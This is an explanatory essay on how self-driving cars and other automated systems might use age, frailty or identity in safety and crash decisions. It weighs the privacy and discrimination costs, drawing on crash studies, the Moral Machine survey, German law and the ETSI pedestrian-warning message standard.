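# Ethical decisions that depend on identifying people, and their cost in privacy

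## What does it mean for a machine's decision to depend on who someone is?

Some automated systems make different decisions depending on who is affected. A self-driving car may brake earlier for a child than for an adult. Hospital software may rank patients by their medical history, and a chatbot may refuse a thirteen-year-old a request that it would grant a thirty-year-old. Facts about the person can make such decisions safer or fairer. But someone has to collect those facts, and people whose age, illness or whereabouts are recorded in a database are easier to track, embarrass and mistreat. In everyday speech, "identifying" a person can mean anything from noticing that someone is there to knowing their name, and the benefits and dangers differ a good deal between these meanings.

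### From a figure to a name

When a self-driving car's cameras and laser scanners pick up a figure at the kerb, the least its software can establish is that a person is present. This is called detection, and it is enough for the most important response, which is to brake for whoever is in the way. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the pedestrian as soon as they began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Nothing in Waymo's account depends on the software having recognised that the pedestrian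 was a child.

Even detection affects privacy, because a sensor that detects people usually captures much more than their presence. In *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018) were early to note that the more information a decision takes into account, the more it may interfere with privacy. They point out that a single camera can invade privacy if someone records or passes on its images without the consent of the people in them. They ask how much data a car should collect for its decisions, who will have access to it, and when it will be destroyed.

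The software may then classify the figure as a broad type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or wheelchair user. This helps the car plan its path, because a cyclist covers more ground in two seconds than a walker, and a wheelchair user cannot hop back onto a high kerb. Classification also introduces new errors. For example, someone pushing a bicycle fits two types, and the car may leave too little room if the software predicts the wrong kind of movement. Some types also reveal something private, as "wheelchair user" does, because a lawyer would treat that engineering label as information about a disability.

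A decision can also depend on an attribute, a fact about the person such as age, sex or illness, that a system either finds on record or infers. In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) tested whether a car in a driving simulator has fewer near misses if it adjusts its braking to a pedestrian's age. Their software classifies the pedestrian as a child, adult or senior from one camera image. If it judges that the pedestrian will not give way, it brakes at distances that depend on the label. Heavy braking starts 9.35 metres from an adult and 13.09 metres from a child. They ran 60 scenarios for each age group and counted near misses, meaning moments with less than two seconds to a collision. When the car used age-specific distances instead of adult distances for everyone, near misses fell from 10 to 4 for children and from 11 to 5 for seniors, and stayed at 2 for adults.

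This is a weaker case for knowing ages than it looks. All the simulated pedestrians moved according to the simulator's default behaviour, so the software gained nothing by predicting how children in particular move. The improvement came from wider margins, which a car could give everybody without knowing anyone's age. Pu and colleagues did not test that option. On their evidence, the age label is useful because it lets the car keep the shorter distance for adults and so hold up traffic less.

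Inferring the attribute also brings new harms. If the software takes a tall twelve-year-old for an adult, the child loses the extra margin. A fleet that logs its inferences builds up a record of where old, young and disabled people walk. For now, many cars would have trouble inferring age, since Pu and colleagues note that large driving datasets such as nuScenes and Argoverse 2 have no age labels from which software could learn.

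Identification means singling out a particular person, either by name or by recognising them when they appear again. It would add little to a car's decision at the kerb. The car might learn that a pedestrian is deaf, or that a boy crosses there every morning at ten past eight. But identification also allows someone to compile a history of a person's movements and link records about them across separate databases. Holstein and colleagues ask whether anyone could connect a car's data about a pedestrian to a phone number, a bank account or health records. If so, the data would also be linked to the attributes in those records, including ones that no camera could detect.

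### Why designers want to know more

How much a system holds about a person is one matter, and what the designers want it for is another. Suppose the software compares possible manoeuvres by the harm it expects each of them to do to each person nearby:

expected harm = P(collision) × P(serious injury, given a collision) × weight

The weight is how much an injury to that person counts. Facts about people can affect any of the three factors, and their role is very different in each.

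Knowing whether someone is a child or an old person can help a vehicle predict their behaviour, which affects the chance of a collision. Children may run into the road. Internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, described a need to distinguish children from adults so that its cars could take additional care around children, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), which drew on reporting by The Intercept. InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue* reports that the documents treated children as a special category because they are unpredictable. A Cruise spokesperson told TheStreet, in *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, that the reporting misrepresented the company's practices. Old people cross more slowly, and poorer hearing and sight make them less likely to notice a vehicle.

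Prediction does not always require looking at the person, though. In the Santa Monica crash, no software could have estimated the age of a child behind an SUV. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians around. The school and the hour are facts about place and time, so only accounting for the other children requires estimating age, and a rough estimate would do.

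Estimating harm changes the middle factor, because the same blow may bruise one person and kill another. In 2023 older Americans on foot were no more likely than younger ones to be hurt by a vehicle, but they were more likely to die, partly because of frailty and fragile bones, according to *Why car crashes are more dangerous*, from the California news site Piedmont Exedra. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted a statistical model to 202 crashes and found that the odds of a serious or fatal injury rise by about 3% with each year of a pedestrian's age. For an impact at 40 km/h (25 mph) with a vehicle of average height, their formula gives a 30-year-old about a 25% chance of such an injury and a 75-year-old about 56%. In US crashes from the 1990s, a 70-year-old pedestrian had the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit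 by a car going 11.8 mph faster, according to Tefft's *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013).

A carmaker could make only limited use of such a formula. For deaths alone, the age effect that Monfort and Mueller found is not statistically significant. They also excluded everyone under sixteen, because a child's height changes how a vehicle strikes the body, so the formula doesn't cover the children Cruise was worried about. Other inputs matter as much as age, and some, such as bonnet height, can be known without looking at the pedestrian. At the average impact speed in the sample, replacing a typical car with a typical pickup truck raises the chance of serious injury from 29% to 60%.

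The remaining factor, the weight, can depend on a person's worth or desert. Holstein and colleagues describe thought experiments in which a car must hit one of several people, who might include a child, a relative, someone very old or very sick, or a brutal dictator. They consider these puzzles misleading as a guide to engineering, and the formula helps to show why. Crash data can inform the two probabilities but cannot supply the weight. A car that counted the dictator's life for less would need to identify him and consult his biography, which is unnecessary if the car gives every person the same weight.

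Age can enter all three factors. Imagine that a car endangers either a 30-year-old or a 75-year-old at the same speed. With equal weights, the injury formula favours sparing the older person, who is more likely to be badly hurt. If the designers instead weight each person by the years of life they have left, it may favour the younger one. People also dispute whether a car should ever make such a choice. But an age estimate that engineers installed for braking could also serve to rank lives without any new sensors, and a bystander would have no way to tell.

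### What the knowledge costs

Privacy harm is the injury people suffer when others collect, use or pass on information about them. The plainest form is tracking, which means following a person's movements or activities over time. Exposure reveals facts to people who should not have them, as when harassers publish a victim's home address. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022), a classification of these injuries by two US law professors, describes several airlines that gave passenger data to the government in breach of their own privacy policies. The courts held that the passengers had not shown any harm.

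Self-censorship is less obvious and probably matters more for safety. When news broke that the gay dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users told the press that they would no longer disclose their status on any dating app. People who stop trusting a system stop giving it accurate information, so a system that relies on what they disclose makes decisions on worse data. A leak can therefore reduce the safety benefit that justified collecting the data.

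Courts have trouble with privacy harms because the injuries are often small for each person, spread over millions, and still in the future when the case comes up. Citron and Solove cite a federal court that turned away people whose biometric data Google had stored without their consent, because Google had not shared it with anyone. They argue that losing control of one's data is itself a harm, since the holder can put it to new uses indefinitely. Legal categories may also miss how people experience these harms. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) treats the Citron and Solove typology as foundational, but points to empirical research in which people experience privacy harms very differently.

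The other harm is discrimination, which Citron and Solove count as a privacy harm since it so often relies on personal data. With data from a period-tracking app, an employer could deny women promotions, or an insurer could raise their premiums. The law usually distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, an attribute such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Age is protected in hiring, for example, so an employer who turns down a qualified applicant for being sixty discriminates directly.

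Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group without good justification. Holstein and colleagues ask whether cars that look for signals from people's devices would more often hit people who carry no device, which could be an example. If those people were mainly small children and the very old, the rule would put them in danger even though it isn't based on age.

Leaving a characteristic out of the data may not keep it out of the decision, because permitted data can serve as a proxy that reveals it. In a segregated city, for example, a home address may reveal race. Proxies can also help people. Piedmont Exedra reports a study in which older pedestrians faced a substantially greater risk of death near hospitals, pharmacies and senior centres. Slowing traffic there would protect older people without using a camera to estimate anyone's age, but only because location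 is a fairly good guide to age.

Under the data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must collect no more personal data than their purpose requires. A car that needs a pedestrian's age group to set its braking distance does not need to store their face. The injury formula also takes the pedestrian's sex as an input. Monfort and Mueller found no significant effect of sex at any level of severity, though with only 202 crashes they could have missed a real effect. A carmaker that used the whole formula would have its software guess the sex of everyone on the pavement for no demonstrated benefit.

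An obvious weakness of minimisation is that the purpose determines how much data it allows. Braking in time requires very little data, but if the purpose is to rank people by worth, a designer could call almost any fact about them necessary.

### Strangers, patients and users

How the harms compare with the benefits depends heavily on the setting. A self-driving car meets strangers and has a fraction of a second to decide, using what its sensors observe. It cannot ask anyone's age, and passers-by cannot opt out. But engineers choose the car's rule well in advance, as Pu and colleagues chose their wider braking distance for children, so outsiders can argue over it before any car uses it.

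Phones that signal a pedestrian's presence to vehicles rely on data that people volunteer, at least in principle, since they can leave the function off. But doing so to protect their privacy makes them harder for cars to notice, and when the function is on, anyone nearby with a receiver can also pick up the signal.

In medical triage, where staff rank patients because they cannot treat everyone at once, identification is mostly a safeguard. A hospital that confuses two patients may give one of them the other's drugs. Staff also have minutes or hours to check a doubtful entry or ask the patient, whereas a self-driving car must decide in an instant. The debate in triage is about which attributes in an already detailed record should affect a patient's place in the queue.

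A chatbot can't see its users, so it has only what they write and what they choose to declare about themselves. A child who wants to get past an age check has a reason to give a false birthday. The company can estimate users' ages from their conversations, which means analysing what everyone writes, or ask for proof of age, which means collecting documents from adults to find the children.

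## What would a car need to know about people to decide whom to put at risk?

A self-driving car's planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, compares many possible paths over the next few seconds. It scores each path partly on how much progress the car makes and partly on how much danger it creates. To score the danger, the planner can calculate the expected harm to each person nearby, again as chance of collision × severity × weight, and add up the results. If designers leave out the weight, everyone counts equally.

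Suppose a car cannot stop in time and has only two paths left. Path A passes close to a middle-aged adult, and path B passes close to an 80-year-old woman. The figures below are made up, but the gap in frailty is about as large as the one Monfort and Mueller found for serious injuries.

| | Path A: middle-aged adult | Path B: 80-year-old woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of collision | 0.10 | 0.10 |
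| Chance of death if hit | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Years of life remaining | 40 | 8 |
| Expected years of life lost | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A car with no information about age has to use the same average chance of death for both people, so the two paths score the same. A car that estimates ages and minimises expected deaths takes path A and puts the younger adult at risk. A car that minimises lost years of life takes path B and puts the older woman at risk, because she has fewer years to lose. The last two cars have the same information, so whether estimating the woman's age protects or endangers her depends on what the car minimises.

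Counting years also requires more data. The choice returns to path A if the adult has fewer than 20 years left, so a serious illness would matter, and the car could probably learn of it only from a medical record. But even a perfect estimate of frailty may not settle the choice. If the chance of hitting the older woman were 0.03 instead of 0.10, path B would also have fewer expected deaths (0.015 against 0.02). Pedestrians freeze, jump back or run, so the planner's estimate of where someone will be in a second can matter more than its estimate of their age.

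Planners can weigh harm in other ways. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their risk in that order. Another scores paths on several measures at once, including total risk, protection of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility for the danger, and a cap on the risk to any individual. These measures can conflict. If path A exposed two people to an expected harm of 0.03 each and path B exposed one person to 0.05, B would have the lower total risk, but A would better protect the worst-off person. Judging responsibility also requires knowing who is breaking the traffic rules, which a car can often detect without knowing anything else about the person.

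### What the public prefers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked the public what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. Visitors to a website saw pictures of two possible outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. In one scene, the brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The software varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018) put the number of volunteers at 2.3 million.

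Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed the probability that respondents would spare a character, averaged over everything else in the scene. The probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for elderly ones. Only the preferences for people over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones were similarly strong. Respondents had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

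Respondents' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their answers, which varied more by country. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. The preference for high-status people followed the same pattern. A carmaker that copied local opinion would therefore give the older woman on path B better odds in Japan than in Latin America.

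The Moral Machine's volunteers were self-selected, and the website never let them say that age should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much adding an equal-treatment option changes people's answers. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose whom the car should kill, and its answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The other could also choose to treat both sides equally, and most people did. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. In a third study, 89.9% of participants preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, rather than one that also considered age, gender and status.

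Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat people equally by not detecting features such as age. Their result seriously weakens the case for age weights based on the Moral Machine. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the preference for saving more people is more robust, since it persists when people can choose equal treatment.

Even a flawless survey might not be a good guide to policy. Lorente (2020), in *Driven towards a moral crash*, argues that majority support doesn't make an algorithm right, and that surveys about the value of fellow citizens are likely to reflect existing prejudice. Respondents in the Moral Machine spared dogs more readily than criminals, for example. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers who refuse to give children special status should be ready to explain why, because there will be a strong backlash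 after the first crash in which a car sacrifices a child, but they don't claim that public opinion should decide the matter.

### Whether to weigh people at all

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, give public opinion a limited role. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a score for how well they match criteria the designers chose, such as age group or profession. A "moral profile" is the rule for combining claims and valences. One profile favours the person with the highest valence unless that would put the passenger at severe risk. Another favours the passenger unless someone with a higher valence would be severely harmed.

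Age can affect both a person's claim and their valence in this scheme. The older woman on path B has a stronger claim than the adult on path A because a collision is more likely to kill her. Her valence might be high in a society that honours old people and low in one that prizes youth. Evans and colleagues want designers to keep these two roles of age separate, and that separation seems to me the theory's main attraction.

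An inspector could then tell whether a car had spared someone because of fragile bones or because of a popularity score. The practical case for counting popularity is that cars can only make roads safer if people accept them, and people may not accept a car that violates their moral expectations.

The theory leaves the choice of criteria open, however, so applying it could require a lot of data. Evans and colleagues note that finer criteria would let a car's decisions track public opinion more closely. They mention health, income and occupation as possible inputs, which might come from passengers, sensors or messages from people's devices. A car built that way would need to know far more about strangers than it could see. Assessing the claims takes much less data. Evans and colleagues base their measure of harm on the change in speed at impact, and they treat a collision with a pedestrian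 as severe above 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h). That threshold is averaged over a whole population, so on this measure the older woman's claim would be no stronger than the younger adult's.

Lorente defends the simpler rule of always sparing the younger person over choosing by popularity or individual merit. Lorente argues that this rule treats people equally over their whole lives. A newborn is almost certain to be the youngest person in any crash, so she has the best chance of being spared. Her protection declines as she ages, because it becomes more likely that someone younger is involved. Everyone goes through the same sequence, whereas a rule based on race would burden the same people all their lives. Lorente also argues that designers should protect privacy by choosing, among morally acceptable rules, the one that requires the least information about people, and a person's age reveals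 much less than a record of their deeds.

Lorente concedes that the rule is awkward when the two people are fifteen and seventeen, or were born a few months apart. Refining it for such cases would require more invasive profiles. The rule also protects privacy less than it seems to, because a car would need people's real ages to rank a 34-year-old and a 36-year-old correctly. Lorente suggests that it could get them from small devices or precise facial recognition. A bigger problem is that the promised equality holds only for people who spend their whole lives among such cars. Someone who is already 80 when the cars arrive would be disadvantaged for being old without having benefited from the rule when young.

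Others hold that a car should not rank people at all. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a car that must hit and kill either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. Lin grants that there are reasons to spare the girl, who has her life in front of her. But the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, commits its members not to discriminate by age, race or religion, and having a reason to discriminate does not make it legitimate. On this view, a person's right not to be killed does not weaken as they get older, fall ill or become unpopular. This position also intrudes least on privacy, because a car that never ranks people doesn't need the facts it would rank them by.

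The car still has to decide. Refusing to swerve would be worse if both people then died, and Lin finds a random choice troubling too, because it settles who lives without deliberation. One could reply that a coin toss at least gives each person the same chance of surviving.

### What German law allows

Germany has gone a long way towards writing this refusal into law. The report of the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out twenty rules. For unavoidable accidents, rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

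Kirchmair shows that the commission's members could not agree on a consistent explanation for the rule. One explanation came from a Constitutional Court judgment about hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. The other was that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a program that reduces every road user's risk equally was in the interest even of the people it later hits. Lorente's argument also asks people to judge a rule before they know what position they will be in when it applies. The second explanation could therefore justify more than the commission wanted to allow.

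The 2021 Autonomous Driving Act kept only part of rule 9. Under section 1e, a driverless car must have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If harm to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Act leaves out the ban on offsetting victims, so it neither requires nor forbids a car to hit one person instead of five. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' safety ahead of that of people outside it, after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put their owners first. Kirchmair criticises the remaining gaps because they leave manufacturers a lot of freedom over life-and-death decisions.

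Section 3(2a) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to take special care around children, older people and people who need help. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake, so as to rule out any danger to them. They cannot do this without noticing who is a child or looks frail. Section 1e of the Act requires driverless cars to obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers, so the same section that forbids a car to weigh people by age also obliges it to take account of age.

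The two provisions are compatible if the duty of care governs ordinary driving and the ban on weighting applies only once harm is unavoidable. Slowing down for a child usually delays the passengers by a few seconds, whereas sparing a child in a crash may mean hitting someone else. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because ordinary driving can also shift a little risk from one person to another. A car that moves over to give a child more room, for example, may end up closer to a cyclist.

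It is also unclear whether a car may use frailty to estimate harm during a crash. In the example, the car that minimises deaths gives both lives the same weight, and takes path A only because the older woman is more likely to die if hit. On one reading, the Act requires this, since a system cannot reduce harm without estimating it. On the other, using 0.5 instead of 0.2 because of someone's age is a distinction based on age, wherever it enters the formula, and it puts the younger adult at risk.

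Rule 9 favours the second reading, because "physical constitution" is hard to interpret as excluding frailty. The Act has no such list and prohibits only weighting, so its wording leaves more room for the first reading, although a court that interpreted the Act in the light of rule 9 could well disagree. Evans and colleagues suggest the cautious alternative of classifying road users only by type, such as cyclist or pedestrian, and by how vulnerable each type is. The car could not distinguish between the two pedestrians in the example, but it could still take into account that both are easier to kill than someone inside a vehicle.

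An expert group appointed by the European Commission was less prescriptive in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. According to Kirchmair, it declined to provide a solution for every dilemma, partly because a car that normally minimises risk might have difficulty switching to a separate dilemma mode. It wanted the public to help work out the answers. The group also recommended redressing inequalities in vulnerability between road users, which could mean that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists instead of the reverse. This approach would give vulnerable people extra protection in ordinary driving, before any choice between victims arises.

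### When every car follows the same rule

Human drivers react to emergencies in different ways, so no group of people is consistently harmed the most. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that software removes this variety. If a manufacturer installs one rule in a whole fleet, every car responds to the same kind of emergency in the same way, and the same kinds of people are harmed each time. Others might accept a single driver's reasons for swerving towards an elderly woman to avoid a child, but a fleet that did so every time would be discriminating systematically by age and sex.

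This pattern can arise without anyone intending it. Liu points out that systems trained separately, but with similar goals and constraints, may converge on the same behaviour. Anyone who challenged the pattern in court would struggle because each decision looks defensible on its own, and the manufacturer can say it only wanted to minimise harm.

One reply to Liu is that an inspector can test a shared rule in advance, which is impossible with the reflexes of millions of drivers. Liu accepts that bias from hand-written rules may be easier to correct. A group that bears a larger share of a much smaller total risk could also be safer than it is now, though its share might still be unfair. Some of the skew may also come not from the crash rule but from sensors that detect some kinds of pedestrian less reliably than others.

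Lin's best-known example shows how an apparently neutral rule can target a particular group. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a car that minimises harm swerves into the one with the helmet. This makes careful riders the preferred targets, and some may stop wearing helmets as a result. The same reasoning would steer cars towards Volvos and other vehicles with a reputation for safety. Hitting the rider without a helmet because he was reckless would amount to punishing him.

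Evans and colleagues think it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision, even though they affect how badly a rider would be hurt. The worry about incentives is probably the weaker part of Lin's case, because a helmet protects its wearer in every ordinary fall, and few riders would give that up to improve their odds in a very rare kind of crash. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, but it doesn't apply to age. The younger adult on path A may resent bearing a risk for being robust, but they aren't being penalised for a sensible choice.

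A helmet is visible from outside, but Liu also imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that signals its owner's identity so that cars steer away from them. Society might first issue it to people it considers especially valuable, such as Nobel laureates. Others would then want one too, and because the device would protect no one if everyone had it, manufacturers would have to introduce ranks. An out-of-control car would then head for the pedestrian with the lowest rank.

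### Sharing out risk without knowing who people are

How often cars face a forced choice between victims is hard to measure because, as Awad and colleagues note, drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have realised they faced one. Scientific American described the starkest cases as thankfully rare. Kirchmair replies that millions of cars will eventually meet even the most extraordinary situations, but thinks that in most of them a car will be comparing probabilities of harm, since it can seldom know who will die. In 2023 Kirchmair called software that distinguishes potential victims by age or profession a distant dream, or rather a nightmare. Distinguishing them by age is now closer, since software that Pu and colleagues tested in a simulator sorts pedestrians into children, adults and seniors from a single image.

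Cars distribute smaller risks all the time, for instance when they overtake or merge. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners usually do this from a one-sided point of view. When a car passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may estimate that the manoeuvre is safe because it can see the other vehicle well, but the other driver cannot see the car and faces more uncertainty. The severity of harm can also be unequal, as when a car collides with a cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise an earlier planner, built on four ethical principles, for ignoring these differences.

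One study compared three versions of a planner in 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The egoistic version counted only the risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic version counted only the risk from everyone else's, and the collective version averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective one accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car had the highest total risk because it took so much on itself. In one merging scenario, the collective car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

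These figures are limited because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set by hand how uncertain those road users were about what it would do. Still, the planner achieved its improvement using information about where others were, how they were moving, how badly a collision might hurt them and how well they could predict the car. It needed no information about their age, health or identity.

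Cars can also reduce harm by exchanging such information directly. Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, simulated three vehicles driving in a line. The first brakes hard for an obstacle and sends repeated radio warnings, some of which get lost. Normally, each of the others brakes as hard as it can once a warning arrives. In the cooperative version, they start braking at times agreed in advance, and the middle car may brake more gently, which leaves more room for the car behind. The harm to each vehicle in a collision depends only on physical quantities:

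harm to vehicle 1 = [m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)] × difference in speed at impact

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two vehicles. If a one-tonne car and a two-tonne van collide with a speed difference of 6 metres per second, the harm is 4 for the car and 2 for the van. The car suffers more harm because it is lighter, without anyone having assigned it a higher priority.

In one scenario, cooperation cut the expected harm from 2.66 to 0.18 and raised the chance of avoiding any accident from 15% to 94%. In another, the cars were too close together for cooperation to prevent a collision, while ordinary braking prevented one 1.8% of the time. But cooperation kept total harm to 2 or less in 88.7% of cases, against 1.8% with ordinary braking. Sidorenko and colleagues left pedestrians out of these simulations, along with the cameras and other sensors that might have alerted a car when a radio warning failed.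 Their method includes a "priority" coefficient for everyone involved, which they set to the same value for all three vehicles, but someone who wanted to rank people would only have to change those coefficients.

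## Who can follow a pedestrian whose phone warns cars?

Cars that coordinate their braking by radio mainly protect the people inside them. A pedestrian can join the exchange by carrying a device, usually a phone, that broadcasts their position and movement to any nearby vehicle. Engineers call short radio messages among vehicles, roadside equipment and people's devices V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything", and they call the message from a pedestrian's or cyclist's device an awareness message.

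A phone's warning helps most when the pedestrian is hidden from view. Suppose a parked van hides a girl until an approaching car is 10 metres from the spot where she steps out. At 50 km/h the car needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road even if it brakes at once, and about 28 if the driver takes a second to react. The van would block even a better camera's view, but a radio signal can get around it. Vehicle radios reach 300 to 500 metres in open country and sometimes less than 100 in built-up streets (Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, *How well can your car be tracked*). Even a message that arrives when the car is 80 metres away gives almost six seconds' notice.

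*Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness; Part 2* (2021), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes a use case in which an obstacle hides a person. Roughly the same thing happened in Santa Monica, where the child ran out from behind an SUV. A device in the child's pocket might have warned Waymo's software before the car's sensors could detect the child, though many children of that age don't carry one.

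### The message, field by field

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness; Part 3* (2023) specifies what the European message contains. Each message starts with a temporary number for the device, the type of road user, and a position with a margin of error, followed by speed and direction. The device sends details that change slowly, such as size, less often, and may include past and predicted paths. It signs its messages so that receivers can check that a genuine participant sent them. The signature does not hide the contents, so anyone in range with a suitable receiver can record them.

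| Field | Contents | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed, direction | Where the person is and how they are moving | Home, workplace and routine, once someone has enough messages |
| Past path (optional) | Up to 40 earlier points | The building the person has just left |
| Predicted path (optional) | Up to 15 points, covering at most 10 seconds | The door they are heading for |
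| Size class | Height up to 1 m, from 1 to 1.5 m, or above 1.5 m | Childhood |
| Sub-profile | Ordinary pedestrian, road worker, first responder, wheelchair user and others | Disability or occupation |
| Phone activity | Typing, calling, reading, playing games, listening to audio and so on | Habits and inattention |

Martín-Pérez, Amador and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Cooperative VRUs*, explain that a pedestrian's device checks its position at least ten times a second. It sends a new message if the person has moved 4 metres, changed speed by half a metre per second or turned by 4 degrees since the last one. The gap between messages ranges from 0.1 to 5 seconds. At an average walking speed of 1.34 metres per second, a person covers 4 metres in about three seconds, so a twenty-minute walk produces around 400 messages from changes of position alone.

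Childhood is the easiest attribute to infer. A typical four-year-old is 1 metre tall and a typical twelve-year-old is 1.5 metres, so the middle size class is mostly primary-school children, with some short adults. Someone with a receiver near a school could pick out the children who walk home alone. ETSI set the 1.5-metre limit for safety, because a parked car hides anyone shorter. But a car that has received the message already has the person's position and can check whether its own sensors detect anyone there. The size class might still prompt extra caution around children, as Cruise's designers wanted, but most of the benefit comes from the position, and a device can leave the size out.

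Disability is harder to conceal. The wheelchair user is a sub-profile of the cyclist, presumably because both move on wheels. A device may mark the sub-profile as unavailable, but its message still identifies the owner as a cyclist. A "cyclist" less than 1.5 metres tall who moves along the pavement at walking pace is probably a wheelchair user or a small child on a bike. To keep a disability private, someone would therefore have to withhold their size as well, and their movement could still reveal it.

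The labels for road workers and first responders reveal a person's job. They are useful for safety, since a driver should expect a road worker standing in the carriageway. They are also a small step towards the "immunity device" that Liu imagined, because a carmaker could program its cars to give more room to people with certain labels.

Phone activity is the only one of these fields for which ETSI asks for a consent form. Unless the user opts in, the device sends the value "unavailable". It sends the same value when it cannot tell what its owner is doing, so an eavesdropper learns little from it. The past path is optional but has no other safeguard of this kind. If its points were 4 metres apart, 40 of them would cover 160 metres, which is often enough to show that someone has just left a clinic or a place of worship.

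### What protects the sender

In clause 6.5.4, ETSI acknowledges that sending awareness messages makes a person safer but reduces their privacy. It is concerned with an eavesdropper who records messages in several places and works out which ones came from the same device. It does not try to protect people from being physically followed, since that requires no radio.

The main protection is the pseudonym, a temporary identifier that the device uses in place of a permanent one and replaces from time to time. Linking means working out that messages sent under different pseudonyms came from the same device. A device has several identifiers, including its station number, its radio address and the certificate used to verify its signatures. If only the certificate changed, an eavesdropper could use the unchanged address to link the old messages to the new ones. ETSI therefore requires the station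 number to change with the pseudonym and provides a way to change the other identifiers at the same moment. An eavesdropper who is listening at that moment can still link the old and new messages.

The message also gives height only as one of three broad classes, because exact dimensions would probably be unique to one person. The user can withhold fields that rarely change.

The remaining protection is the cluster, a group of people close together whose devices don't all broadcast. *Non-Negotiated Implicit ETSI VAM Clustering* (Valle, Bleckert et al., 2026) describes a leader that broadcasts for about 3 to 20 people within 3 to 5 metres while the other devices stay silent. Clusters exist mainly to relieve a crowded radio channel, but the silence also hides individuals. A device that leaves a cluster after skipping some messages should take new identifiers, so that an eavesdropper who heard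 it join and leave cannot link the two by identifier.

Clusters offer the least protection to people who walk alone. Valle and colleagues cite an earlier large-scale evaluation in which clusters formed mainly in crowded areas, so a woman walking home at night would rarely be in one. A device must also leave its cluster and start transmitting at once if a vehicle gets too close. ETSI allows a device that has just left a cluster to include its past path in its messages. Unless the device first deletes the points it recorded under its old pseudonym, an eavesdropper could use them to identify its earlier messages.

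ETSI lists several risks that remain even when all these mechanisms work. A transmitter's tiny physical peculiarities can identify it whatever number it sends. A combination of common facts, such as a size class and a sub-profile, may be unique. A device with few certificates may reuse one weeks later, and a device whose certificates have unusual validity dates stands out from nearby devices.

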